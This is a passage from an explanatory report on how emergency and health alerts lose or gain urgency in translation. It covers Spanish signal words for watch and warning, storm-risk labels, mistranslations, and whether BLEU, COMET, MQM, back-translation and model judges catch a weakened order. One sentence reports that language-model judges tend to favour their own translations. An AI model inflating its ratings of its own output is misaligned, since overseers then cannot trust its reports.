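|---|---|---|
| *emergencia* | 4.11 | Weather Service: tornado emergency, for confirmed catastrophic tornadoes |
| *amenaza* | 3.75 | FEMA social media graphics: watch |
| *alerta* | 3.63 | some broadcasters: warning |
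| *advertencia* | 3.51 | Weather Service: advisory; FEMA: watch, but warning in its graphics |
| *aviso* | 3.33 | Weather Service and FEMA: warning |
| *vigilancia* | 3.27 | Weather Service and FEMA: watch |

In the Weather Service's set, *aviso* ("warning") scored only 0.06 of a point higher than *vigilancia* ("watch") on a five-point scale. *Advertencia*, the word for an advisory, which ranks below a warning, sounded more urgent than either. Graphics from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had the order backwards, with the word for "watch" scoring higher than the word for "warning".

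Respondents of Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, other Hispanic and non-Hispanic origin all ranked *emergencia*, *alerta* and *amenaza* as the most urgent words and *aviso* and *vigilancia* as the least urgent. This agreement helps an agency that can send only one Spanish text to the whole country. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues recommended keeping *vigilancia* for "watch" and changing "warning" to *alerta*, which would widen the gap in urgency between the two terms from 0.06 to 0.36. They rejected *emergencia* because it was already used for the rarest alerts. They preferred *alerta* to *amenaza* partly because respondents who spoke no English found *alerta* more urgent, and partly because FEMA already used *amenaza* for a watch.

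These results concern how strong the words sound rather than their accuracy, since *aviso* is a correct dictionary translation of "warning". Trujillo-Falcón told NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, that *aviso* is more like advice from a parent. NOAA also announced that the Spanish terms lack the urgency of the English ones. That claim goes beyond the data, because the researchers never asked English speakers to rate "watch" and "warning". English speakers might also hear little difference in urgency between the two words and have learned what each one means.

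Respondents also rated the words in isolation. A real alert also tells people to seek shelter immediately, which could make up for a mild headline. Nobody measured whether it does, or what people would do on receiving either version. The sample also underrepresented the people who most depend on translation. Only 3% of respondents spoke no English, compared with 8% of US Spanish speakers, and 22% were not Hispanic, compared with 6%. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for some of these differences, but the results for people who speak only Spanish still rest on a few dozen respondents.

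### What US agencies have changed

In 2022 the Weather Service promised to consider the findings before formalising its Spanish terms. By August 2026 it had not adopted *alerta* everywhere, and may not have adopted it at all. Its Nashville office still had a tornado safety page explaining that a *vigilancia* means "prepare" and an *aviso* means "take action". Spelling out the action is a reasonable remedy for a weak signal word, but it helps only people who have read the explanation or receive the instruction with the alert.

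The misleading position of *advertencia* would matter less if the National Weather Service stopped issuing advisories. The agency has decided to replace most "Advisory" headlines with plain language while keeping "Watch" and "Warning", a change it originally planned for no earlier than 2024. Its *Public Information Statement 26-62*, dated September 2026, still lists advisories among the agency's alerts. According to *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026), the agency's AI translation programme was serving 31 offices by 2026, so the choice of terms now affects more than a few bilingual forecasters.

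The Storm Prediction Center, a branch of the Weather Service, publishes a forecast that ranks the risk of severe storms in five categories. Even English speakers often confuse them, swapping "Marginal" with "Slight" and "Enhanced" with "Moderate". In 2015 the centre changed its Spanish terms for the categories to ones it had drawn up with a bilingual meteorologist. Linguists at Pennsylvania State University later proposed a different set.

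| Risk, lowest to highest | English | Spanish from 2015 | Linguists' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal | *Mínimo* | *Mínimo* |
| 2 | Slight | *Leve* | *Bajo* |
| 3 | Enhanced | *Elevado* | *Moderado* |
| 4 | Moderate | *Moderado* | *Alto* |
| 5 | High | *Alto* | *Extremo* |

*Elevado* can mean much the same as *alto* ("high"), yet the Storm Prediction Center used it for a lower risk than *moderado*. At least one television station had moved it to the top of the scale. In *Assessing Public Interpretation of Original and Linguist-Suggested SPC Risk Categories in Spanish*, Bitterman, Krocak and colleagues (2023) compared the centre's 2015 words with a set suggested by linguists. They randomly assigned 1,050 Spanish speakers to see either the 2015 words (519 people) or the linguists' words (531 people) in scrambled order and rank them from lowest to highest risk. A majority of those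 who saw the linguists' words put them in the intended order, while those who saw the older set had difficulties similar to those of English speakers. The centre adopted the linguists' words after discussing the results with the researchers.

This is stronger evidence than the urgency ratings because participants were randomly assigned to see different wordings, so the difference in ranking most likely comes from the words. It is still evidence about understanding, not about taking shelter. The successful translation was also the less literal one. It rendered "Moderate" as *alto* (high) and "High" as *extremo* (extreme), which a reviewer checking word for word would probably mark as mistakes. The English labels misled English readers, so a literal translation would have passed on the confusion.

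The forecast uses red for the second-highest risk, but both English and Spanish speakers ranked red as the highest, and changing the words could not fix that mismatch.

### Lost force and plain errors

Virginia weakened its message when it translated "the vaccine is not required" as *la vacuna no es necesaria*, which can also mean "the vaccine is not necessary". The Virginian-Pilot first reported the wording in January 2021, after a member of the state's vaccination advisory group complained, but the health department defended it. Its communications director told WRIC that many Spanish speakers understood the intended meaning, that nobody would force them to get the vaccine.

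She may well have been right about many readers, but the sentence can also be read the other way, and the department was relying on each reader to choose the right meaning. The replacement stated that the vaccine would not be compulsory, that there was no legal penalty for refusing it, and that the department recommended getting it. It both rules out compulsion and gives advice. The original English phrase only ruled out compulsion, so readers had to work out that "not required" did not mean "not recommended".

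The department was using Google Translate to offer its site in more than 90 languages. The reporting concerned Spanish, which many Virginians speak, including a member of the state's advisory group who could spot the problem. KFF Health News' *Spanish Translation On Virginia Website Says Vaccine 'Not Necessary'* also cites a Richmond Times-Dispatch report in which immigrant advocates and certified translators criticised the state's translations more broadly. They argued that neglecting translation showed a lack of investment in people who already had less trust in the health system. None of the coverage reports whether anyone skipped a vaccination because of the sentence.

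A plain error changes the facts or produces nonsense. For example, in May 2026, a Spanish page about severe storms from the National Weather Service office in Paducah, Kentucky, asked readers whether they knew the difference between *un reloj* and *una advertencia*. The English must have been "a watch and a warning", but *reloj* means a watch that tells the time. Nothing on the page identifies the translator, though some other sentences are garbled enough to suggest unedited machine output.

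The same question also shows how a translation can lose force. *Advertencia* is a sensible word for "warning" in ordinary Spanish, but the Weather Service uses it for an advisory, and Nashville uses *aviso* for a warning. A Spanish speaker who moved from Paducah to Nashville would see a different word for the same alert from the same agency. The Paducah page also switches forms of address, from the familiar *¿Conoces…?* in the question to the formal *Conozca…* in the next sentence.

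Readers can see a nonsensical error. Someone who finds a clock in a tornado leaflet will probably suspect a bad translation and look for help. *No es necesaria* reads as natural Spanish and gives readers no reason to suspect an error. Errors of fact can be just as hard to notice, though. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym, 2026) reports an experiment with an earthquake leaflet in which fewer than half of Spanish readers correctly understood a machine-translated instruction about sheltering in doorways.

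Some errors depend on where the reader comes from. The Council of Graduate Schools' *How Joseph Trujillo-Falcón Is Reshaping Weather Communication for Multilingual Communities* quotes Trujillo-Falcón on rip currents, the strong currents that pull swimmers out to sea. The Weather Service had translated the term as *resaca*, which means "hangover" in much of Latin America. He recalled that people went to the beach during what amounted to "hangover warnings". *Resaca* is also an established Spanish word for the backwash of waves, so the translator may have chosen it with some care. Trujillo-Falcón gives no numbers, and people go to the beach despite clear warnings too, so the story is better evidence that the word was confusing than that it changed what people did. He added that Arabic speakers often use one word for both tornadoes and hurricanes, which call for different precautions.

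### Trust in the translation

People may also ignore a translation that is accurate and sounds right if they don't trust its source. During the pandemic, researchers in Melbourne, where people speak more than 270 languages at home, conducted over fifty interviews with representatives of different language communities. Two of the lessons, as Ayvazyan and colleagues summarise them, were that human translators working without software could not keep up with so many languages in so little time, and that readers had to trust a translation before it could help change their behaviour.

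The Melbourne researchers also noticed that health authorities were turning to go-betweens in each community. Some go-betweens reworked machine-translated text into something more accessible, often audio or video. This could help with both trust and register, since the message comes from someone familiar who knows how the audience talks. But the authority no longer controls whether the message keeps a word like "must". The interviews were with representatives, who may see trust differently from the people they represent, and the interviews don't measure how much behaviour changed.

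In a later project, the group tested machine-translated warnings about bushfires, sharks and contaminated water in Chinese, Greek, Arabic and Dari. Focus groups found mistakes that could have led to deaths. These findings are mainly about accuracy and whether people could tell what to do, but a reader who spots a dangerous mistake in one warning has reason to distrust the next, even if its tone is good.

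For the Natural Hazards Center's *La Voz de la Experiencia*, the geographer América Gaviria Pabón interviewed 25 Spanish speakers around Tampa Bay, Florida, a year after Hurricane Milton struck in October 2024. They told her that alerts in Spanish had helped them understand the situation, trust the information more and feel surer of what to do. Yet some who understood the warnings stayed at home because they were unsure about shelters or worried about transport, costs or leaving their belongings. Stronger wording would not have given them transport or access to a shelter. Others learned what to do from friends and neighbours who knew hurricanes, particularly people from Puerto Rico and Cuba.

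### Whether wording changes what people do

*Linguistic Challenges in Severe Weather Communication* (Pabón, Krocak and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of English and Spanish speakers, combined surveys of 14,341 people from 2018 to 2023. On average, fewer Spanish speakers than English speakers got tornado forecasts and warnings, understood them or acted on them. A mild translation could contribute to that gap, but so could unfamiliarity with tornadoes or the lack of an alert in Spanish, and comparing two language groups can't separate these causes.

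An experiment could test the effect of tone by randomly giving people a milder or stronger translation of the same alert, with the facts held constant. In *Mas Allá de las Palabras*, Gaviria Pabon used a survey experiment to study how Spanish speakers judge AI translations of tropical storm alerts and how those judgements affect their response. She measured whether people understood and believed the alert, thought it applied to them, felt able to act, and expected acting to help. These steps should lead to action, but her Tampa Bay interviews show that people can complete all of them and still stay at home.

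Agencies' practice gives no clear standard for how strong a message should be. *Linguistic and Cultural Considerations for English–Spanish Short Message Risk Communication Best Practices*, a doctoral dissertation, compares Guatemalan government tweets about two storms in 2020 with US messages about Hurricane Helene in 2024. The strength of commands differed between Spanish and English, as did the politeness that strengthened or softened them. US phone alerts mostly used verbs for physical actions, while the Spanish messages also used verbs for mental actions. Reviewers judged that few of the Guatemalan tweets told people how to protect themselves from the particular storm. Translating the others faithfully would not make them more useful.

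Making every message stronger is risky. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom to choose is threatened want to take it back, for instance by refusing to do what they are told. He called this reactance. In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested the idea with messages urging students to floss or to limit their drinking, some in forceful, controlling language. Students who felt a message threatened their freedom responded with anger and critical thoughts, which were associated with less favourable attitudes to the advice.

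This is a good reason to be careful with health advice. If a translation system turns "we recommend the vaccine" into Spanish *debe vacunarse* ("you must get vaccinated"), it adds pressure that the authority chose not to apply, and some readers may push back. It is much less clear that reactance matters in an emergency. Flossing is a personal habit with a distant benefit, while boiling water during a warning can prevent illness that day. The Japanese respondents who approved of NHK's blunt tsunami calls in 2024 were giving opinions about the calls, not deciding whether to evacuate, but their answers suggest that people tolerate such orders when they can see the danger.

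The same distinction applies to formal and familiar address. A familiar "you" might make a health leaflet seem friendly or an evacuation order seem less official. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to change only the pronoun and verb ending. The Japanese surveys did not do this.

Overstating danger can also weaken later warnings. In a 2009 paper, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of false alarms went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study covered warnings with no tornado, not translations that sounded too strong. The result may still apply to translation, because readers who take each watch for a warning will see many "warnings" come to nothing, even if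 the English forecasts were good. The data are observational, so areas with many false alarms could also differ in ways the economists missed.

Trujillo-Falcón recalled that when Hurricane Harvey brought heavy rain to College Station, Texas, Spanish speakers there didn't understand the difference between a watch and a warning and began to panic. This is one person's recollection, but it describes readers overestimating the danger, whereas most people who discuss *aviso* assume that readers underestimate it.

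Timing also affects how people judge a warning. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception of Smartphone-Based Earthquake Early Warnings* (2026) covers posts by people who received earthquake alerts on their phones. The alerts came in two strengths, and people valued "Take Action" alerts for giving them time to prepare and "Be Aware" alerts for confirming that there had been an earthquake. Those who valued the extra time were far more likely to report taking action. People overwhelmingly called alerts inaccurate if they arrived during or after the shaking, and were more likely to find them unclear if they arrived during it.

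The alerts weren't assigned at random, so the posts can't prove that the stronger wording caused people to act. People close to the epicentre may have had a stronger alert and a better reason to move. But the results are still a reason not to delay a tornado or earthquake alert to find the perfect word, because readers may treat a late alert as wrong even if it conveys the urgency well. Agencies can choose words such as *alerta* and *aviso* months in advance, as Aguirre recommended after Saragosa.

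## Can standard translation scores detect a change in force?

An agency that has already chosen the word *alerta* may still not know whether its software keeps the rest of an alert as firm as the English. Bilingual staff can't check every machine translation in every language before it goes out, so agencies and developers rely on automatic scores. Most of these scores measure shared wording or similar meaning. They may fall when "must" becomes "should", but some fall further when a translator reorders the sentence and keeps the "must".

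### Counting shared words

BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, dates from 2002 and is still in wide use. It compares a machine's output with a reference translation, which is a human translation of the same text, by counting the word sequences they share. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the fraction of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. BLEU then multiplies the four fractions, takes the fourth root and applies a penalty for short outputs, which *English Please* (2025) sets out in a study of translated bug reports:

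BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four fractions, and c and r are the lengths of the output and the reference in words. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many people multiply it by 100.

Suppose the reference translation is "You must boil tap water before drinking it". The example is in English to make the differences easy to see, but the arithmetic is the same in Spanish or Vietnamese.

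| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU | Still an order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You should boil tap water before drinking it | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 0.71 | no |
| Boil tap water before drinking it | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.72 | yes |
| You must boil the water before drinking it | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.50 | yes |
| Before drinking tap water you must boil it | 8/8 | 4/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 | yes |

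The fractions for the sentence with "should" multiply to 0.25, and taking the fourth root gives a score of about 0.71. "Boil tap water before drinking it" matches perfectly but is two words shorter than the reference, so the penalty reduces its score to e^(1 − 8/6), or 0.72. BLEU therefore gives a firm order and a piece of advice almost the same score. The last sentence keeps every word of the reference and the full force of the order, but it scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

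Developers often smooth BLEU to avoid such zeros. One common method adds one to the top and bottom of each fraction for sequences of two or more words. This raises the score of the reordered sentence to 0.42 and that of the sentence with "should" to 0.75, so the ranking stays wrong. A second reference with the other word order would solve the problem for this sentence, but someone would have to anticipate that word order.

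BLEU also doesn't account for how much a changed word matters. "You cannot boil tap water before drinking it" would score 0.71, the same as the sentence with "should", because each has one word that isn't in the reference translation, in the same position. BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets, where the software adds up the counts over many sentences before calculating the score. That makes it more useful for comparing two systems, but a single weakened order then has almost no effect on the score.

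### Scores that learn from human ratings

COMET is a neural network that learns to predict the rating a person would give a translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) writes it as

COMET(s, h, r) = f(enc(s), enc(h), enc(r))

where s is the source text, h the machine's output and r the reference. The encoder, enc, is a multilingual language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. A smaller network, f, turns the three lists into a score, and developers train it on translations that people have already rated. COMETKiwi, a variant, needs no reference and compares the output only with the source. XCOMET also marks the passages it treats as errors.

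MetricX also starts from a language model and learns from human ratings. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) uses it on legal texts and describes it as focusing on semantic correctness and factual consistency.

Learned scores should handle "Before drinking tap water you must boil it" much better than BLEU does, because the meaning hasn't changed. But the same tolerance for different wording may lead them to miss a change from "must" to "should". A sentence that advises boiling and one that orders it are otherwise the same in content, so the lists of numbers that represent them may well be close. Whether the score falls depends largely on whether the people who rated the training examples marked such changes down.

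*Redefining Machine Translation on Social Network Services with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a learned score that is barely affected by a difference in style. It compares two Chinese versions of "you are not my type", one literal (你不是我喜欢的类型) and the other slang that literally means "you're not my dish" (你不是我的菜). XCOMET gives the pair 0.97 and BLEU gives it 0.29. BLEU's score reflects the difference in wording, but it doesn't measure which version suits a dating app.

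In languages with little training data, learned scores can also miss that a translation is in the wrong language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation models for 1,600 languages, had to combine its learned scores with language-identification software because all the models it tested tended to produce text in the wrong language. Register is harder to judge than grammar or naturalness, which the paper says none of its automatic scores can adequately judge in the least-resourced languages.

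### People marking errors

The usual scheme for human reviewers is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Reviewers highlight each error in a translation, assign it a category and rate how serious it is. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, and local conventions such as currency formats. Register is a subcategory of style, alongside awkward and unidiomatic phrasing. *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of MQM to translations between English and seven Arabic dialects, and that version has no separate category for force.

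In a study by Magdy and colleagues, reviewers found 6,113 errors in translations by six language models. Under MQM, they classed 60% of these as "mistranslation" and only 31, or 0.5%, as errors of register. The reviewers explained that they had used "mistranslation" for anything that fitted nowhere else, including errors of illocutionary force and wrong honorifics. Magdy and colleagues then sorted the same errors into a more detailed scheme, which placed 104 of them, or 1.7%, in a category for speech acts. Another 97 concerned forms of address. The reviewers had noticed these errors, but the MQM totals did not show them separately.

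The sentences came from television dialogue, so the percentages are weak evidence about public notices. For example, the largest category in the new scheme, with 904 errors, covers models that wrote formal Standard Arabic where the task called for a dialect. That is a mistake in television dialogue, but Standard Arabic is the normal language of official notices in Arabic-speaking countries.

Seriousness affects an MQM score more than the category does. A minor error counts 1, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. Magdy and colleagues add up these weights and divide by the length of the translation in words:

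score = max(0, 100 × (1 − sum of weights / number of words))

The first mistranslation of the boil-water notice weakens two orders in about 36 words. If a reviewer finds "it is a good idea to boil" only slightly awkward and records two minor errors, the notice scores 94 out of 100. With two major errors it scores 72, and with two critical errors it scores 0. The reviewer notices the same change each time, but the agency could publish the notice or discard it depending on how serious the reviewer thinks the change is.

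Reviewers often disagree about how serious an error is. Magdy and colleagues had two people mark 377 items and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 for the broad category of error and 0.43 for seriousness. An agency could reduce this disagreement by defining seriousness by the error's effect on the reader. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), a study of English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts, calls an error major if someone relying only on the translation "would be materially misled". Under that rule, "it is a good idea to boil" would count as a major error. But the same study treats differences of style and register as acceptable variation, so a reviewer using its categories would have to recognise that a weakened order is more than a matter of style.

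Magdy and colleagues also compared the expert reviewers' scores with sentence-level BLEU. The correlation was only 0.29, so BLEU accounted for about 8% of the variation in the reviewers' scores. They attribute the weak correlation partly to dialect, honorifics and similar choices, which word matching doesn't capture well.

### Translating back into English

An official who doesn't read Vietnamese can't directly judge an alert translated into it. The common workaround is back-translation, in which a second system translates the alert back into English and someone compares the result with the original. It is cheap and can expose gross errors, such as "watch" coming back as "clock".

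Back-translation can miss a loss of force because the second system may restore it. If the Weather Service's software translates "tornado warning" as *aviso de tornado*, a system translating this back into English will very probably produce "tornado warning", because that is the standard equivalent. The result would match the original exactly, although Spanish speakers in the 2021 survey found *aviso* barely more urgent than *vigilancia*, the word for a watch. *Alerta de tornado* could easily come back as "tornado alert" and score lower, even though the same people found *alerta* more urgent than *aviso*.

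Back-translation loses some differences. The three German commands for boiling water, addressed to a stranger, a child or a group, all translate back into English as "Boil the water". Comparing the two English texts therefore can't show that a utility has addressed a whole city using the form for a child.

Back-translation can still reveal other changes in force. *M-GATE* (2026) uses round-trip translation to test language models and devotes 26 of its 100 sentences to indirect speech, hedging, irony and unclear attribution. In one of them, the speaker denies calling a man a liar but points out that his figures differ slightly from those in the source documents. If the sentence comes back as "He lied about the figures", the implied accusation has become explicit. *M-GATE* calls this "pragmatic flattening". The change would be just as visible if a boil-water order came back as "It is a good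 idea to boil tap water".

When a message is translated into another language and back, a change in the English doesn't show which translation caused it. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of whether small language models preserve emotion, used Google's Gemma model to translate English messages into Polish and back. One message came back as "Good luck! Hang in there!" with a basic instruction and as "Go get 'em, tiger! You got this!" with an instruction about emotion. The two suggest quite different moods, but an official who saw only the English would not know what a Polish reader had received.

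### The Weather Service's checks

The US National Weather Service depends on back-translation more than most agencies that describe their methods. LILT, the company that supplies its software, measures quality by how well the model predicts human translators' edits. But the Weather Service also sends out translations that nobody edits, and LILT doesn't calculate that score for them. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes what the agency's team built instead. A separate model with no training on weather texts translates each alert back into English, and software scores the result against the English original, sentence by sentence. A dashboard shows which languages and types of message need attention.

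The team started with BLEU, partly because it allows comparisons between suppliers. They found that it did not capture fluency or meaning and could penalise translations that were correct but short. Smoothing helped somewhat. They tried four more scores, but three of them, which compare characters or count edits, gave artificially low results for names and numbers. They settled mainly on BLEU and COMET.

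Using a separate model to translate the Spanish back into English is sensible, since a system that translates in both directions could undo its own mistakes. But the software compares English with English, so the Spanish that residents read affects the score only through the second model's translation. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues describe the method as a way to check that scientific terms keep their meaning, and don't present it as a test of tone.

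They illustrate the method with the title of a hurricane forecast, "Tropical Weather Outlook".

| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred human translation | *Perspectiva sobre las Condiciones del Tiempo en el Trópico* | *Aperçu des conditions météorologiques tropicales* |
| Machine translation | identical to the human one | *Prévisions météorologiques tropicales* |
| Back in English | Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics | Tropical weather forecast |
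| BLEU (above 50 good, below 15 bad) | 6.6 | 0 |
| COMET (above 0.7 good, below 0.3 bad) | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The Spanish machine translation matches the human translation exactly, but COMET scores it far below the French one, which replaces the human translator's *aperçu* ("overview") with *prévisions* ("forecast"). Three other scores also favour the French. By the team's own thresholds, four of the five scores rate the Spanish as bad. One of them counts the edits needed to turn the back-translated English into the original, as a percentage of the original's length. The Spanish needs six edits for a three-word title, or 200%, and the French needs one, or 33%.

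This three-word example is enough to show that a higher round-trip score doesn't guarantee a translation closer to the one the agency prefers. The Spanish lost points because *perspectiva* came back as "perspective". But one phrase can't show how often COMET ranks translations in the wrong order, or how good the agency's Spanish and French are. It also doesn't show that the French is wrong, since a French speaker might find *prévisions* natural. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues say that they chose the phrase to illustrate how the scores respond to back-translation and that BLEU is unreliable on short texts. Scores on full alerts could be much more reliable, and the agency will need human ratings of complete messages to find out.

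The agency's public website also lets readers give each translation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and human reviewers look at the ones that readers disliked. This brings in people who read the language, but a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the alert was wrong, rude or too mild, and the agency hasn't yet analysed the ratings.

### What the scores miss

Merx and colleagues compared translations that language models produced with and without a description of the audience and purpose. With the description, a model judge (a language model that rates texts in place of people) gave higher marks for meaning and suitability. The older scores fell in all five languages, XCOMET by 0.014 to 0.049 and ChrF++, which counts shared characters, by 3.7 to 11.1 points out of 100.

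In 21% to 50% of cases from conversation and social media, the judge preferred the adapted translation but COMET scored the other one higher. For how-to texts and general web pages, the figure was closer to 10%. One reason for the gap is that the human reference translations were rather formal, so suitably casual translations scored worse. A boil-water notice is more like a how-to text than a chat between friends, so the scores may be less misleading for public warnings than the larger figures suggest.

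The judge had an obvious advantage over the older scores because it had access to the description. Its marks also agreed better with those of human raters. For preserving meaning, its correlation with them ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across languages, compared with 0.27 to 0.62 for COMET. For suitability, its correlation was lower, ranging from 0.54 in Khmer, which has many honorifics, and 0.57 in Ukrainian to 0.82 in French. Switching to a larger Google model that reasons before answering did not help, and slightly reduced agreement with people on suitability.

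In *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 22 translation systems on short, emotional comments and also found that scores for general quality and tone could rank systems differently. XCOMET, the general-quality score, placed Hunyuan-MT-7B, a specialised translation model, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, by 75.9 to 75.1. A model judge told to rate only tone and style reversed the order, giving Hunyuan 3.28 and Claude 3.58. Both scores ranked NLLB last. XCOMET is probably adequate for choosing between a poor system and a good one, but the difference between the scores matters more when the systems are close in quality.

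*Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) reports that human translators preserved the feeling of a text better than machines did. Subjective words were especially prone to change, becoming more specific in human translations and vaguer in machine ones. Common measures of similarity between a text and its translation did not detect these changes. In a warning, a similar shift toward vaguer wording might turn "dangerous" into "bad".

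All three studies concern register, tone or sentiment in everyday writing. None tested whether COMET or MetricX gives a lower score to a translation that turns an order into advice. Their results make it unwise to assume that the metrics do, but don't show how often they fail to.

### Can a model judge replace people?

Users can tell model judges what to look for, but these judges are expensive to run at scale. Although earlier work had found that a method in which a GPT model marks MQM errors agreed well with people, *Reasoning Before Translation* left it out because it would have cost more than $3,000. That would be a large expense for a town's water utility, though not for a national weather service.

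*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports on language models that marked errors under MQM and a simpler scheme. The models had particular trouble with minor errors, rare categories and text in the wrong language or variant. Register errors are rare and usually minor under MQM, so they are among the errors models are most likely to miss. Human reviewers also agreed poorly with one another, which limits how well any judge could match them.

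*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a paper on translating memes, reviews earlier research and reports that agreement between model judges and people varies widely with the language pair, the subject and the marking scheme. Model judges also tend to favour their own translations. An agency that uses the same model to translate its alerts and to approve them should therefore expect scores that are too high.

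*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) shows that words such as "must" and "ought to" can lead language models to see an obligation where people see none. For example, a model that reacts to the keyword could take the recommendation "You must try the new café" for a duty. The study didn't involve translation. If a model that judges translations has the same bias, it would probably be good at noticing that "must" had become "should", but it might mark down "Boil tap water", which is an order without the keyword. It might also accept the German *müssen nicht* ("do not have to") as a translation of "must not", since *müssen* looks like "must".

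### Scores that take the brief into account

Defenders of the existing scores argue that many of these failures come from using them without saying what kind of translation is wanted. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *When the Gold Standard Isn't Necessarily Standard*, make this case with social media posts, where one project wants translators to tidy up slang and spelling and another wants them to keep them as written. They call reference-based scores "implicitly style-aware" because the reference already reflects somebody's decision about style.

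Gemma's COMET score for translating football tweets into German rose from 83.2 to 85.6 when it followed the guidelines that the human translators had used. On a set of posts whose human translators had tidied up the language, telling the same model to preserve informal features lowered its score from 76.4 to 74.5. In both cases, COMET gave higher scores to translations that matched the style of the reference.

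With guidelines from a project that keeps most slang and odd spelling, Gemma's translations of football tweets scored higher on COMET (86.2 compared with 83.2) but lower on COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference translation (78.8 compared with 79.4). Nishimwe and colleagues conclude that COMETKiwi gives higher scores to standard language regardless of the guidelines. On a set of French posts, people judged which of two translations followed the guidelines better, and COMET's choices agreed with theirs somewhat more than COMETKiwi's did (a kappa of 0.56 compared with 0.46). This part of the study used only 50 sentences per set.

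Standard scores can be defended quite well for public warnings. Alerts are repetitive, so an agency could have a bilingual specialist write references with the right signal word, form of address and strength of command. A translation that used *alerta* would then gain credit for matching the reference. But even with a good reference, BLEU can score a firm command far below advice if the command's word order differs from the reference. Defenders can also fairly argue that scores for comparing systems were never meant to approve individual alerts, though the Weather Service uses its scores to find individual sentences that need attention.

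A more ambitious approach is to start from the translation brief, which specifies the readers and what the text should achieve. MQM already assumes something like this. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) quotes MQM's definition of a good translation, which requires accuracy and fluency "for the audience and purpose", and criticizes researchers who use MQM for often leaving the purpose unstated.

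One study compared five English versions of corporate statements from 33 Japanese companies, including the companies' own translations, raw Google Translate output and a ChatGPT revision of that output based on a brief. Two professionals marked errors, weighting style errors at 1.5 and accuracy errors at 0.7, and found the fewest weighted errors in the ChatGPT revision. Eighteen English speakers, nearly all with degrees in fields such as finance, ranked the versions by overall appeal and on average put the ChatGPT revision first and Google Translate last. But Google Translate's output scored highest on the automatic metric COMETKiwi (0.830), above the ChatGPT revision (0.810).

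The differences between COMETKiwi's scores were small, and only two of the 24 people recruited to mark errors finished the job. Investors also like a company's statement for different reasons than those that lead residents to boil water. The weights are the most useful part for a public agency because they show that a project can decide in advance which errors matter most. Kayano and Sugawara based theirs on existing Japanese translation guidelines, and they didn't grade errors by seriousness because their texts contained no high-stakes content such as financial figures. A water utility would need a high weight for accuracy and a separate, equally high one for force, so that a weakened order isn't counted as awkward phrasing.

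Nishimwe and colleagues suggest giving a model judge the same guidelines as the translator. For the boil-water notice, those guidelines would tell the judge which sentences the utility meant as orders. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) objects to BLEU and COMET because they measure translation quality and not whether people manage to communicate. It builds on two ways to make judges more dependable, which are to use a panel of different models and to replace one overall mark with small claims that a judge can check separately. A judge could check whether the notice tells residents to boil the water and whether it promises clean water by Thursday. These questions need no reference translation, but someone has to write them before the alert goes out, and people who read the language must confirm that the judge answers them correctly.

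## How can the force of a message be specified and tested?

The authority has to record what force it meant each sentence of an alert to have before anyone can check whether a translation has kept it. Professional translators usually work from a specification for the whole job. Kayano and Sugawara list eight items it can include and treat three as essential: the purpose of the translation, its readers, and its style, register and tone. For the boil-water notice, these might be "keep residents safe", "households in Texas" and "official but plain". They would help a translator choose the formal *hierva* over the familiar *hierve*, but they wouldn't show that the last sentence is a forecast and must not become a promise.

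### A force profile for each sentence

A utility could add a force profile that covers each sentence separately. The profile below is an illustration and not an existing standard.

| | "Boil all tap water for one minute before drinking it." | "Do not give unboiled water to infants." | "We expect the supply to be safe again by Thursday." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | order | prohibition | information (a forecast), with some reassurance |
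| Strength of obligation | must | must not | none |
| Time pressure | from now until the utility lifts the notice | the same | none, and Thursday doesn't end the order |
| Stated certainty | not applicable | not applicable | likely, not guaranteed |
| Relation to the reader | a public utility with authority over tap water, addressing adults it doesn't know | the same | the same |
| Deviation allowed | may include "please" where official orders normally do, but may not make boiling optional | may sound slightly sterner, but may not become advice | may sound slightly less sure, but may not become a promise |

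The row for the act records what the sentence is used to do, whatever its grammar. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) gives the example of someone who warns children off the ice by telling them it is thin. A utility should likewise list "The tap water is contaminated" as a warning, not as information.

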